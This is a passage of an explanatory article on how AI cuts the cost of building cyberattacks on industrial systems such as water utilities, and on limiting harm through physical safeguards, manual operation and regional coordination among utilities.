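Suppose an attack costs \$200,000 to develop and \$1,000 each time it is used. An unusual plant is then worth attacking only if the attacker gains at least \$201,000 from it. If 100 plants are identical, the development cost is spread across all of them, and the attacker needs to gain only \$3,000 from each. If AI cuts the development cost to \$2,000, the unusual plant is also worth attacking for \$3,000, so being different protects it much less.

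Attackers are already trying to build such tools. US agencies have warned about AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, and in November 2026 Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with a system for finding flaws and turning them into attacks. The security firm Dragos reported that several groups had moved from exploring industrial networks to working out how to disrupt physical processes. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that AI could let activists and others learn from public manuals what only well-funded states used to know.

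Defence has not become easier for everyone to the same extent. John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, described to SC Media a water utility with one IT person responsible for "everything from email to the PLCs". In their warnings, governments tell that person to patch immediately, divide the network and install specialised monitoring. AI can help with some of this, for example by explaining a warning or checking a configuration. But someone still has to drive to a pumping station to replace a controller, and the utility might not trust AI to change the settings of one that is running. Watters sells security services, as do most of the people who make this argument, but the attacks of July 2026 support it.

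Physically harmful attacks may have stayed rare for reasons other than cost, however. Harrington thinks that organised criminals mostly avoid hurting people because it is bad for business, and that states fear retaliation. If so, making attacks cheaper will not change their decisions much. It matters more for people who want to cause damage, do not fear the consequences and have so far lacked the skill, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Defenders would also find it hard to remove the incentive for a government that gains politically from the alarm an attack causes, even when the attack does not interrupt the water supply.

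### Keeping the harm within limits

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told SC Media that expecting a small utility to defend itself against automated attacks was not "a fair fight". He wanted to give local teams more help to contain intrusions and keep essential services running, rather than focus on preventing every intrusion. This approach has the best record so far in infrastructure, where stored water, manual operation and saved programs limited most of the damage in the American and Polish attacks.

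Physical limits, such as a relief valve or a full water tower, also work even if attackers find flaws faster than defenders do. A town that relies on them still has to maintain the valve and practise running the pumps.

Even if the harm at each site is limited, the total can be large when an attack disables many sites. Suppose a county has four operators who can each run two sites by hand. An attack that disables six sites causes inconvenience, but one that disables 20 leaves 12 with nobody to run them. Automation makes the larger attack more likely. Watters suggested regional coordination and shared detection tools, which would let utilities lend each other staff and warn each other sooner. Utilities that use the same contractor might still need help on the same day.

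An average can also hide the most serious harm. A utility could suffer more attacks and still be better off, because six attacks a year that each stop the water for two hours do less harm than one that stops it for three days. But preventing short outages, however many, would not make up for one attack that poisoned the water. A limit on harm has to hold for the worst attack, including one that disables the alarms and goes unnoticed.

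A robotaxi has few physical limits to rely on and only seconds to reach a safe state, so its company has to keep finding and repairing flaws quickly to contain the harm. A water plant with good physical limits can take longer to find and repair them.
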